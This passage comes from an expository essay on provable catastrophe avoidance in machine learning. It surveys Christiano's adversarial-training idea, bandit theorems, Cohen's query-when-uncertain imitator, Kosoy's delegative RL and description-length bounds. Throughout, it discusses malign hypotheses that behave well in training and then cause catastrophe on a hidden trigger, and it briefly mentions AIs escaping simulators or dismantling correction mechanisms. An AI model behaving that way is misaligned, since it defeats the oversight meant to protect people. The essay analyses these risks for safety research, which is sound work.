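This procedure would deal with the 10,000 groups in the table. The search would find an environment containing critical hour 1, Group 1 would open the gate in simulation, and the judge's verdict would remove Group 1. The same would happen to the other groups. The learner would still use up its entire allowance, but no water would leave the reservoir.

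The obstacle is the size of the search. A gauge with 1,024 marks, read once an hour, can produce $1{,}024^{24}$ sequences of water levels in a day, or about $10^{72}$, and each further hour multiplies that number by 1,024. Christiano calls this exponential search the big problem with the algorithm.

Christiano's practical substitute is adversarial training. A second AI plays the environment and wins if it can draw the agent into a catastrophe. The agent trains on every game it loses, and the real episode begins once the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row. The hope is that if the adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano expects serious problems with this method and doesn't think it can work alone. For example, a malign hypothesis could cause a catastrophe only after the agent receives a message with a valid digital signature from the dam's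 owner, which the adversary can't forge. The full search over all environments would include that message, but a search by trial and error would almost certainly miss it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to avoid this kind of inference in its research on estimating what a trained network will do. Its rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, even a low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to believe that the average loss is low. A series of failed attacks is still weaker evidence about the one input on which a malign hypothesis would misbehave.

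### Who can judge a catastrophe?

The proof also depends on the judge. Christiano accepts a human judge for weak systems, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a person. He therefore wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the agent and understands what it is doing. Nobody has shown how to build that team, and if it misses a kind of catastrophe, hardening won't stop the agent from causing it.

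In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objects to the assumption that some policy is safe whatever nature does, because it can't hold if the judge looks only at outcomes. The commenter rmoehn replies that Christiano's two conditions for a catastrophic record already cover this. Shah says he knows the conditions but is asking how such a judge would work in practice. It would presumably have to assess whether it was knowable that the agent's actions would cause something bad. In that case, Shah says, the procedure trains the agent to avoid foreseeable catastrophes, which is a weaker result than never letting one happen. He thinks the essay should have flagged this requirement, and rmoehn eventually agrees.

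Shah also doubted at first that learning with catastrophes was necessary. He argued that a corrigible agent, meaning one that cooperates with people who want to correct it, would know enough to avoid catastrophes even if it wasn't very capable. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that training may produce an agent that only looks corrigible on the training data and turns malign after deployment, which is the same difficulty as with Shut and Switch. Shah accepted Dai's conclusion that something like learning with catastrophes might be needed to get a corrigible agent in the first place.

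A third suggestion, from a commenter called avturchin, is for the agent to learn to predict the judge's verdicts and carry that predictor with it. The agent should also avoid plans that a small change would make catastrophic. This would help with clumsy plans, such as a car drifting between two pedestrians. But the predictor is also learned, and even if it is guaranteed to make only a few mistakes, one of them could still be catastrophic.

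### Catastrophes as a bandit problem

The search would be much shorter if the learner had some idea where to look. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proposed a way to use such knowledge, and two theorems from 2016 develop her proposal. In both, the choice among n policies is a bandit problem, in which a learner sees results only for the option it picks. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1/τ, where τ is the designers' tolerance for risk, perhaps $10^{-20}$. Ordinary rewards are at most 1, though the first theorem allows a different maximum.

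That enormous cost ruins the standard bounds, which depend on the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. Suppose the learner can experiment freely for a while, with a simulator or human overseers assessing the results, and must then settle on one policy. To find a policy within ε of the best with a standard algorithm, it needs a number of trials proportional to

$$\frac{n\,(1+1/\tau)^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

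times a factor for how confident it wants to be. With τ at $10^{-20}$, the term in brackets contributes $10^{40}$.

In the first theorem, the learner has a guess for each policy about the situations in which that policy would cause a catastrophe. The guess can be poor, but it must assign each of these situations at least 1/a of its true share of the policy's risk. The learner tests policies on situations drawn from the guess and caps the penalty. The term in brackets then becomes $(1 + a(1+\varepsilon))^2$, which does not depend on τ. If a is 100 and ε is 0.1, the term contributes about 12,300 instead of $10^{40}$.

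This huge reduction comes almost entirely from the guess. If the guess leaves out even one catastrophic situation, a is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A malign hypothesis would presumably pick a situation that nobody had thought of. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the distribution of situations it will meet after training, and that its failures during training are harmless, which would be false if the AI could escape from its simulator.

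In the second theorem, an adversary chooses the situations, and there is no separate training phase. Each round, the learner picks a policy and either runs a trial, which earns no reward but reveals the policy's reward and risk, or acts for real. Over T rounds, the number of trials and the regret both grow roughly in proportion to $T^{5/6}$, with high probability and for any value of τ. For a million rounds, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000. A million rounds can earn at most a million units of reward, and one catastrophe subtracts $10^{20}$, so regret this low does imply a tiny chance of catastrophe.

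So a regret bound can rule out catastrophes if the loss function assigns them a large enough loss. But the learner needs advance information about when to be careful. The theorem assumes it is given an overestimate of the probability with which it should check each policy in each round. When the risk exceeds a small multiple of τ, that estimate reaches 1 and the learner always makes the round a trial. In total, the estimates may exceed the ideal rates by only a constant factor. The theorem shows that the learner can run all these trials and still meet the regret bound. It doesn't show how to get such estimates for malign hypotheses, which would probably take a great deal of data from simulations or human labellers.

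Both theorems require at least one policy with no risk of catastrophe. For many systems, doing nothing would be such a policy, but a self-driving car in traffic can't safely do nothing. The number of trials in the first theorem grows in proportion to the number of policies, n, and the bound in the second grows with $\sqrt{n \ln n}$. Both bounds are manageable for a few dozen policies but useless for the $2^{1,000,000}$ hypotheses that a million bits can describe, even with a perfect alarm.

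### Are good averages and no catastrophes enough?

Christiano's research plan was to train each AI under the supervision of a person assisted by copies of the previous AI. He hoped the resulting AI would perform well on average and never fail catastrophically. In an online discussion of the plan, he said that a shift in the data was tolerable if the system could retrain, but that a system that failed by "deciding that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism" meant to correct it was a harder case. He hoped to train models to stay very far from doing anything irreversible, even if this made them overcautious.

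A critic in the discussion replied that even both properties together might not be enough. An average adds up the value of separate decisions, but decisions often matter in combination. A wrong character in a computer program matters only if the rest of the program works. Copies of an AI that have to meet somewhere need to choose the same place, so no choice can be scored properly on its own. Subtracting a penalty for the worst decision doesn't fix either case. Christiano answered that catastrophe avoidance was never meant to fix them. He would score each decision by its marginal effect and leave the hard judgements about combinations to the overseer. The ban on catastrophes was meant to keep any one decision from becoming too important, though he granted that it couldn't do this in every case.

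Another objection was that an AI helping with something as large as preventing nuclear war can't treat catastrophe as a side issue. Dividing the job into many small decisions works if the errors are independent, because a vote can correct them, but it fails if a wrong model of the world makes all the decisions go wrong together. Christiano agreed that the risk of catastrophe couldn't be separated out and said he had spoken carelessly.

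If a system's total regret is 1,000 below its proven limit, it can answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without exceeding that limit. Christiano called it "extremely infeasible" for the designers to make the system use up this allowance in training. They would have to know the exact bound, which they don't, and find every mistake the system could make.

He proposed to apply the bound to a tester instead, because repeated tests can turn a guarantee about averages into one about the worst case. The tester looks for an input on which the main system would do something terrible, and it can try many times on the same frozen system. If it fails 10 percent of the time, 10 percent of the tests are useless, which is far less serious than the main system causing a catastrophe 10 percent of the time. If the tester might fail 1,000 times in a row, the designers can run 1,001 tests so that at least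 one works. Those tests would probably still be a tiny part of the cost of training.

Applying a mistake bound to the tester is better than applying it directly to the gate, because a failed test doesn't cause a flood. But the bound only makes the tester nearly as good as the best tester in its comparison class. If every tester in the class would miss the signed message from the dam's owner, running the test a million times won't help. Christiano conceded that simply asking for a bad input wouldn't work, and that finding a version of the task that did work was an important research goal. He said "we are just screwed anyway" if there was no way to train a model and certify it as benign.

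His questioner also worried that the AI could incur the unused regret at any time after deployment, and that correcting it would take human feedback, which might be horribly slow compared with the AI's actions. Christiano agreed that this could happen. He thought that if the rest of his plan worked at all, there was a better than even chance of reducing the human's role to small queries or removing it entirely.

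## An imitator that asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree

In hour 1,000 at the dam, a program that acts on the mixture's forecast could flood the valley. But the two remaining hypotheses, Shut and Switch, contradict each other, and a program that detected this could ask the operator what to do. Cohen and colleagues built their imitator on this idea. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns to it, and otherwise leaves the decision to her.

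### One decision, step by step

At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It goes down the ranking and keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it. It stops at the first one that fails. The hypotheses it has kept form the top set.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns to it.
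4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator queries the demonstrator, and she chooses the action.
5. After a query, it updates the posterior weights. After an action of its own, it leaves them alone.

If θ is the probability of a query and π(a) is the probability that hypothesis π gives to action a, then

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{top set}} \pi(a).$$

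The designers choose the caution parameter α in advance. A smaller α admits less likely hypotheses to the top set, so the imitator is more cautious and makes more queries. The parameter also limits the top set to 1/α members, because the least likely of n hypotheses has at most 1/n of their combined weight.

Suppose the reservoir is half full and three hypotheses about the operator are left. *Rarely* assigns a probability of 0.1 to her opening the gate, *Sometimes* assigns 0.3 and *Usually* assigns 0.8.

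| | Posterior weight | "Shut" | "Open" | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Sometimes | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Usually | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Imitator with α = 0.05 | | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Imitator with α = 0.01 | | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

When α is 0.05, the imitator ignores the hypothesis Usually because its weight is below the 0.05 needed to enter the top set. Rarely and Sometimes both assign at least 0.7 to "shut" and at least 0.1 to "open", so the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. When α is 0.01, Usually enters the top set, and the imitator asks for help with probability 0.7.

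If Sometimes is correct, the operator would open the gate with probability 0.3. With α at 0.05, the total probability of an open gate is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16, where the second term covers the cases in which she opens it after a query. The total for "shut" is 0.84, which is 1.2 times her own 0.7. In general, if the correct hypothesis is in the top set, no action can be more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. If Usually is correct, an α of 0.05 is too high, because the imitator leaves the gate shut 70 percent of the time without asking the operator, who would leave it shut only 20 percent of the time.

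For the first 999 hours, Shut and Switch both predict "shut" with certainty, so once the imitator has dropped Coin and Open, it can run the gate without asking. In hour 1,000, Shut gives an open gate a probability of 0 and Switch gives a shut gate a probability of 0. Both minimums are therefore 0, and the imitator is certain to ask. The operator leaves the gate shut, which rules out Switch. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says that queries become infrequent but are still well timed, because a hypothesis that waits to mislead causes a query when it tries to.

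### Keeping the correct hypothesis in the top set

All of this depends on the correct hypothesis staying in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there for the imitator's whole life with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The proof uses the inverse of the correct hypothesis's posterior weight. If w is 1/1,000, the inverse starts at 1,000, and its average never rises. It can go up by chance when the demonstrator does something unusual, but the probability that it ever reaches 100,000 is at most 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, explain this with a bet. If the inverse reached 100 times its starting value more often than that, someone could make a profit on average by buying at the start and selling when it got there. A hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least α is always in the top set, so the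 correct hypothesis can drop out only if the inverse rises above 1/α.

With α at a hundredth of w, the chance of failure is therefore at most 1 percent over the imitator's whole life. If the operator would never open the gate while the reservoir is full, the correct hypothesis gives that action a probability of 0, so the minimum is 0 whatever the other hypotheses predict. A malign hypothesis can lower the probability that the imitator takes an action by itself, which leads to more queries, but it can't raise that probability above the demonstrator's own. In the table of 10,000 groups, the imitator would ask the operator in every critical hour instead of causing a flood.

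The difficulty is choosing α. It has to be well below w, and Cohen and colleagues suggest a few orders of magnitude below. But the designers don't know which hypothesis is correct, so they have to estimate w, and the paper gives no general guidance on how to do this.

A commenter on the 2021 post describes what happens when α is too high. Suppose there are $10^{10}$ equally weighted hypotheses, and all except the correct one predict the operator's actions correctly until the same moment, when they all predict an action that would kill her. With α at $10^{-4}$, the top set has room for only 10,000 hypotheses and probably excludes the correct one. All the hypotheses in the top set then predict the lethal action, so the imitator takes it without asking for help. With α below $10^{-10}$, the top set includes every hypothesis, and the correct one's disagreement blocks the action. Cohen agreed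 that a small enough α can make the probability that the correct hypothesis always stays in the top set as high as desired.

### The price in questions

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and completely useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore also limit the queries. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of available actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

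The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, which is weaker than limiting the number of queries. For example, if an imitator asks with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step t, the sum of cubes is about 2.6, yet the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and never stops asking. But the theorem does limit how often the query probability is high, since the expected number of steps on which it is at least one half is at most eight times the bound.

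The factors in the bound come from the steps of the proof. A mixture of only the top n hypotheses has a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3, which depends on 1/w rather than its logarithm, as with the top-hypothesis predictor. The proof then compares this mixture with the mixture of the top n − 1. They differ only in the nth hypothesis, which may have as little as a share α of the weight. Its error can therefore be up to 1/α times as large as the mixtures' errors, and its squared error up to $1/\alpha^2$ times as large as theirs. Since the top set can have 1/α members, adding up their squared errors gives a factor of $\alpha^{-3}$. The exponent on θ rises from 2 to 3 because the imitator learns from the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ.

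The bound grows faster than 1/w, although it appears to be proportional to it, because α has to be smaller than w. This makes $\alpha^{-3}$ larger than $1/w^3$, and multiplying by 24|A|/w gives at least 24|A|/$w^4$. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the dependence "effectively quartic" in 1/w. Halving w multiplies the bound by about 16.

They call this disappointing and don't know whether a better rate is possible, but they argue informally that watching the demonstrator for a while first would often help.

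In the example of the gauge with 1,024 marks, there are two actions and w is 1/1,024. Setting α to w/100 keeps the chance of failure below 1 percent, and the bound is then about $5 \times 10^{19}$. But in this case the imitator asks at most 1,023 questions. Every hypothesis is a fixed rule with enough weight for the top set, so any disagreement makes the imitator ask, and each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. It asks all 1,023 questions in the earlier worst case, where the water rises one mark an hour. The imitator has turned the top-hypothesis predictor's mistakes into questions without reducing their number. Christiano's objection to the method starts from a similar case.

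### How closely events follow the demonstrator

The other three theorems describe what happens when the imitator runs, and all assume that the correct hypothesis stays in the top set. The first concerns the difference between the imitator's own probabilities and the demonstrator's. In the example with Sometimes, the imitator's 0.7 and 0.1 fall short of the demonstrator's 0.7 and 0.3 by 0.2 in total, which is the query probability. The total shortfall equals the query probability at every step, so the differences shrink along with the queries. The sum of their cubes has the same bound as the query probabilities, divided by 1 − α/w.

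People usually care more about what happens in the world than about individual choices, and small differences can build up. The fourth theorem compares two probability distributions over everything that happens in the first t steps, one with the imitator in charge and one with the demonstrator choosing every action. If s is the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities, the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is at most

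$$\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2} \;-\; \ln\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right).$$

This grows more slowly than t, so the average divergence per step goes to zero. The divergence is large if the imitator often does things that the demonstrator would hardly ever do. It increases much less in the reverse case, so some events may happen only when the demonstrator is acting.

This theorem and the next assume that the environment and the demonstrator are what Cohen and colleagues call fair, meaning that neither reacts to who chose an action. An operator who stops paying attention because the program now handles most hours would break this assumption.

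A small divergence from a trusted person isn't always enough for safety. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (2025) shows that a limit on KL divergence from a Bayesian model of a trusted policy doesn't reliably control an advanced reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent looks for high-reward behaviour that the limit still allows, whereas the imitator of Cohen and colleagues has no reward to pursue.

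The last theorem is about a bad event that would have had a small probability p under the demonstrator. In the form that comes out of the proof, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct hypothesis is in the top set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{27\,W(x)^3}, \qquad x = \frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}},$$

where W(x) is the number z for which $z e^z = x$. As p goes to zero, so does the bound, but only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of p. It is below 1, and so gives any information at all, only when p is less than $e^{-t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}$. For the gauge over a single day of 24 hours, this is about $e^{-31{,}000{,}000}$.

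The first step of the same proof gives a more useful bound over short periods. Each step can make a course of events at most 1 + θ times as likely, and θ is at most 1, so over t steps the imitator can make any event at most $2^t$ times as likely as it is under the operator. Over 24 hourly steps, the factor is about 17 million, so an event with a probability of one in a trillion under the operator would still have a probability below 1 in 50,000. Over a year, the factor is $2^{8760}$, and this bound is also useless unless the event has probability 0 under the operator.

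Cohen and colleagues value the theorem because it doesn't need a limit on how bad an event can be. Earlier work on imitation bounded the loss per step, as Hutter did in his umbrella and sunglasses example. Cohen and colleagues argue that people have usually kept truly devastating events very unlikely, so an event whose probability rises from $10^{-9}$ to 1 percent is more worrying than one whose probability rises from 1 to 2 percent. Analyses that bound the loss treat these two increases alike.

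Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the chance of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. He expected the number to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Cohen thought the method could achieve something like this but hadn't proved it, and his closest theorem also depends on w. He was 75 percent confident that this was a weakness of the proof rather than the algorithm.

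### Half a million hypotheses about a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on their imaginary travel agency, with its 531,441 lists of twelve probabilities. At each step, the first client needs a restaurant with probability 1/4 and the other two with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise nobody needs one, and every hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator does nothing. The demonstrator can answer the four yes-or-no questions in 16 ways or do nothing, so she has 17 possible actions.

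Each client wants the recommendations to follow a particular list of four probabilities, and quits if some other list makes the recommendations so far more than 100 times as likely. A client who always insists on a Michelin star quits after a single restaurant without one. Clients who quit never come back, so the example is a small test of catastrophe avoidance.

With α at $10^{-14}$, the imitator queried the demonstrator 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit. Clients need a restaurant about 12,300 times in that many steps, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4 percent of the requests.

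The posterior weights at step 1,000 of one run show how cautious the imitator is. They imply that the demonstrator had already answered 44 requests from the second client. The leading hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 on the first question, 1 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 1 on the fourth, so the answers no, yes, no, yes have a probability of 2/9. A rival that gives "yes" 2/3 on the third question makes those answers half as likely. The rival has only about one four-millionth of the leader's weight, but that is far above α, so the imitator uses the lower probability and chooses these answers with probability 1/9. The lowest probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers add up to 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of a query whenever this client needs a restaurant.

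The theorem on queries gives a very different picture. The reported posterior weights fit a prior that gives every hypothesis equal weight, so w is 1/531,441, and the bound is

$$17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2 \times 10^{50}.$$

No probability is greater than 1, so the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asks every time. The bound would rule nothing out until the program had run for $2 \times 10^{50}$ steps, which would take about $7 \times 10^{42}$ years at one step a second. The bound is this large partly because α is very small, which limits the chance of losing the correct hypothesis to about one in 190 million. But even if α were raised to w, which would remove the guarantee of keeping the correct hypothesis, the bound would still be about $3 \times 10^{25}$.

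A rough calculation explains the actual number much better. A rival drops out of the top set when its weight falls to about $10^{-14}$ of the leader's, so its relative weight must halve about 47 times. When the correct probability of "yes" is 1/3 and the rival's is 2/3, an answer halves the rival's relative weight two thirds of the time and doubles it one third of the time. A net halving therefore takes three answers on average, which gives about 140 answers per client, or 420 in total. Chance and the slowest of the four questions raise the total somewhat. By this estimate, halving α would add about nine queries, but it multiplies the theorem's bound by eight.

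So the theorem is far from tight for this class, and it can't explain why the imitator asked so few questions. Learning is easy in this example because every answer is evidence about every rival for that client and no hypothesis can change its predictions later, so the example doesn't show that few questions would be enough in general. A class of the same size could consist of the correct rule and 531,440 fixed rules that each depart from it on a different day. The same algorithm would then need 531,440 queries, which is still far below $2 \times 10^{50}$ but more than a thousand times the number the travel agent had to answer.

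### Delegation to an advisor

Vanessa Kosoy had already used the same mechanism in reinforcement learning, and commented under the 2021 post that it was "exactly the method" of her earlier paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The paper starts from the problem of traps, which are states that permanently ruin an agent's prospects. If one action earns a reward of 1 for ever, another leads to a state that earns nothing for ever, and the agent doesn't know which is which, no algorithm can do well in both possible worlds. Kosoy points out that many standard methods with guarantees explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for a spaceship or in surgery.

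In her setting, the agent can delegate any action to an advisor and then observe what the advisor does. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and what the advisor would do. The agent discards every hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η, which plays the role of α. From time to time, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it delegates if any surviving hypothesis assigns probability 0 to the advisor taking that action.

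Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent can therefore regard anything the advisor might do as safe, and will eventually see it take good actions. The advisor can otherwise be quite incompetent. If no action is dangerous, an advisor who acts completely at random satisfies both assumptions.

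The number of delegations has a simple explanation. When the agent delegates because of a disagreement over its planned action, hypotheses with at least η of the weight predict that the advisor would never take that action, and others with at least η give it a probability above ε. The advisor's choice then provides an amount of information of order ηε, on average. Since the agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, it has only ln N to learn, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

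$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

The threshold η has to be well below 1/N, since the probability of discarding the correct hypothesis can be as high as about ηN. This is the ratio α/w again, with w equal to 1/N. If N is 1,024, η is a hundredth of 1/N and ε is one tenth, the formula gives about seven million delegations, times an unknown constant. Apart from a logarithm, the number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/w, which is much better than the fourth power. But Kosoy's proof covers only finitely many hypotheses and worlds with finitely many states, and its assumption about traps allows no exceptions. Cohen asked her whether the agent's risk was bounded if the advisor would fall into some trap with probability $10^{-9}$. She confirmed that the 2019 paper gives no such bound, but said that the result extends easily to advisors whose chance of an unsafe action is much smaller than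 ε. She needs more from the advisor than Cohen does because her agent is supposed to outperform the advisor, whereas his only has to imitate the demonstrator.

Kosoy weakened her assumptions in stages. In the essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), only the advisor sees the reward, and she has to know the world and choose better actions with higher probability. Kosoy noted that the speed of learning depends on the prior, and that she would like to bound the damage an adversary could do by controlling part of it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from October of that year, has the weaker pair of assumptions. Kosoy still considered them unrealistic for humans, because they require an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. The next month, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* allowed the advisor to make things worse while a catastrophe is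 approaching, provided that she acts sanely once the danger has passed. In some limiting cases, the agent then almost certainly prevents a catastrophe that the advisor alone would almost certainly fail to prevent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Kosoy's work, wrote in *New paper* (2019) that the models still made "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions".

### A pessimist with a mentor

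Cohen and colleagues took the idea of a minimum over plausible hypotheses from the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter. This agent also learns from rewards. Its hypotheses describe the world, and it collects the most likely ones until their combined posterior weight exceeds a threshold β, perhaps 95 percent. It finds the lowest expected reward each plan has under any of these hypotheses, and chooses the plan for which this is highest. It can ask a mentor to act instead, and is more likely to ask if she would earn more reward under its hypotheses about her. It always asks if every plan's worst-case expected reward is 0.

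The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take a flood in the valley, and consider a hypothesis that matches the real world exactly until the first flood and then predicts a reward of 0 for ever. As long as there has been no flood, no observation can separate this hypothesis from the correct one, just as nothing separated Shut from Switch. In this case the untestable rival is helpful. If β is close enough to 1, the rival stays among the hypotheses that the agent considers, so any action that would cause a flood has a worst case of 0, and the agent does something else or asks. Let $w_E$ be the rival's prior weight. The probability that the agent ever causes the first flood by its own action is then at most

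$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The designers never have to define a flood, but they do need a class of hypotheses rich enough to include such a rival for any event that a program of limited complexity could recognize. But the rival's prior weight is again in the denominator. If describing the rival takes 100 bits, a 99 percent guarantee requires 1 − β to be about $8 \times 10^{-33}$.

Cohen and Hutter assume much less about the mentor than Kosoy does about the advisor. They require only that her policy is among the countably many that the agent considers. To conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen, they must also trust her not to cause it herself, but she doesn't have to recognize it. They point out that a human supervisor may fail to see that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry out that sequence by accident.

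The pessimistic agent doesn't imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time, whatever its level of caution β. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that the probability of a query goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. At the time they knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in worlds this general, and traps make bounds on regret impossible there. Imitation is an easier problem because the learner has to predict only a person who will answer its questions. Cohen and colleagues obtained finite bounds for it the following year.

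## The bounds with realistic description lengths

### One dangerous day for every hypothesis

In a comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case in which any safe learner must ask many questions. There are N hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, all but one of the wrong hypotheses predict the right action, and the remaining one implies that this action would be catastrophic. The learner doesn't know in advance which decision is the exception.

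At the dam, there could be 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the operator and 1,024 days on which the reservoir is dangerously full. On each of these days, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The dissenting hypothesis is wrong on 1,023 of the days, but on the remaining day it is correct, and following the majority would flood the valley. The program can't tell which day that is, because every day it has only a large majority against one to go on, so it has to ask the operator.

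The answer eliminates only one hypothesis if the majority is right, but if the odd one out is right, it eliminates all the others and the program never has to ask again. So the program asks at most 1,023 questions, and about 512 on average if the exceptional day is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence. Designers could let it skip some questions, but each day it follows the majority without asking adds 1/1,024 to the chance of a flood, so accepting a 1 percent chance lets it skip only ten.

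Christiano concluded that the number of questions must grow in proportion to 1/w, unless the learner can use some other feature of the hypothesis class. Cohen agreed, though he pointed out that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, because earlier answers rule out some hypotheses. He wrote that the dependence was "certainly no better than that", and the bound he had proved was worse.

A majority vote would make only one mistake in this example, and its limit is ten. The limit is logarithmic because each mistake eliminates at least half of the weight, and rounds on which the majority is right don't count toward it. A program that must never be wrong has to ask on those rounds too, because it doesn't yet know whether the majority is right, and nearly every answer removes very little weight. Picking out one hypothesis from 1,024 takes 10 bits of information. If every question divided the hypotheses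 evenly, each answer would provide one bit and ten questions would be enough. When a question divides them 1,023 to 1, the answer provides about 0.011 bits on average.

Christiano found the wrong hypotheses in his own example "pretty weird" and suspected that there weren't many like them. But he said that exploiting this would require a future result that gives a tighter bound than one that depends on w alone.

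### From 20 bits to 100 trillion

He also estimated w. He thought it was probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$, which corresponds to a description of more than 100 trillion bits, or 12.5 terabytes. (Web copies of the comment have lost their superscripts and print the number as "2−1014". Christiano mentions models of a trillion bits later in the discussion, so $10^{14}$ is the natural reading. The alternative, 1,014 bits, would fit a whole person into about 127 letters of text, and 1/w would still be about $10^{305}$.)

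The table below gives the bounds for four description lengths $K$, with $w = 2^{-K}$. The second column gives the bound on the number of mistakes a majority vote makes, and the third gives the approximate number of questions in Christiano's case. The last column gives the bound Cohen and colleagues proved on the sum of the cubed query probabilities, for two available actions and $\alpha = w/100$.

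| K in bits | Logarithmic: mistakes | Linear: questions | Quartic: sum of cubed query probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | about 1 million | $6 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 100 | 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $10^{128}$ |
| $10^6$ | 1 million | $10^{301{,}030}$ | $10^{1{,}204{,}128}$ |
| $10^{14}$ | 100 trillion | $10^{3 \times 10^{13}}$ | $10^{1.2 \times 10^{14}}$ |

If single mistakes do little harm, the first two entries in the logarithmic column are excellent. The third could still be useful for a system that makes billions of small decisions. The fourth is of little use, because a program that made one decision per second could be wrong every time for three million years without exceeding it.

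Only the first entry in the linear column is usable. A million questions would take 120 years at one an hour, but a team of demonstrators could answer that many about a faster process. At 100 bits, the table's number is about three thousand times as many questions as a program would have asked at a billion per second since the Big Bang.

No entry in the quartic column is usable, and a larger w wouldn't change that. The formula gives 960 million when w is 1/2, and 72 million even when w is 1 and there is nothing left to learn.

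### Measuring the description length of a trained model

Measuring K for a person would require a complete model of the person, which nobody has. The nearest substitute is probably a language model, which learns to imitate what people write. Researchers have recently measured the description lengths of such models to explain why large networks do well on new data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, explicitly connect these lengths to w by choosing a simplicity prior in which K is the model's compressed size.

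The simplest way to compress a network is to store each parameter less precisely. The best methods use four bits or fewer per parameter with little loss of performance, so a model with a billion parameters fits in four billion bits. But this size depends on the number of parameters, so it is just as large when the model has hardly learned anything.

Another method describes the training instead. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains, a sender encodes each piece of training text using the model's current forecasts, then trains the model on it. The receiver decodes the text and repeats the training, so the message contains both the text and the finished model. Subtracting the bits the finished model would need to encode the same text leaves an estimate for the model alone. This is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues applied this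 method to the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their estimate grows roughly as 600,000 times the square root of the number of parameters, reaching tens of billions of bits for the largest model.

The subtraction is only a heuristic, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls the resulting estimates crude. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports it by proving that the difference is an upper bound on the parameters' description length. But this is the length in a code built around the training algorithm, and such a code gives short descriptions to the parameters the algorithm is likely to produce.

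The shortest descriptions come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026). In this method, a student model generates candidate texts for its own training, and a stronger teacher model picks which one the student trains on. The receiver has the same untrained student and random seed, so it can generate the same candidates. The message records only the teacher's choices, which takes few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree. Models with 100 million parameters compressed to less than 4 bits per parameter. For language models trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the usual ratio for making the best use of computing power, the rate was near 1 bit per parameter and fell as the models grew.

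So a language model with a billion parameters has a description of roughly a billion bits, which is between the last two rows of the table. At this rate, a model would need at least 100 trillion parameters to reach Christiano's figure. His estimate may be much too pessimistic, but correcting it hardly matters. With K at a billion, 1/w has about 300 million digits. Compressing the model twice as well would still leave 150 million digits. To get down to a million questions, K would have to fall to 20.

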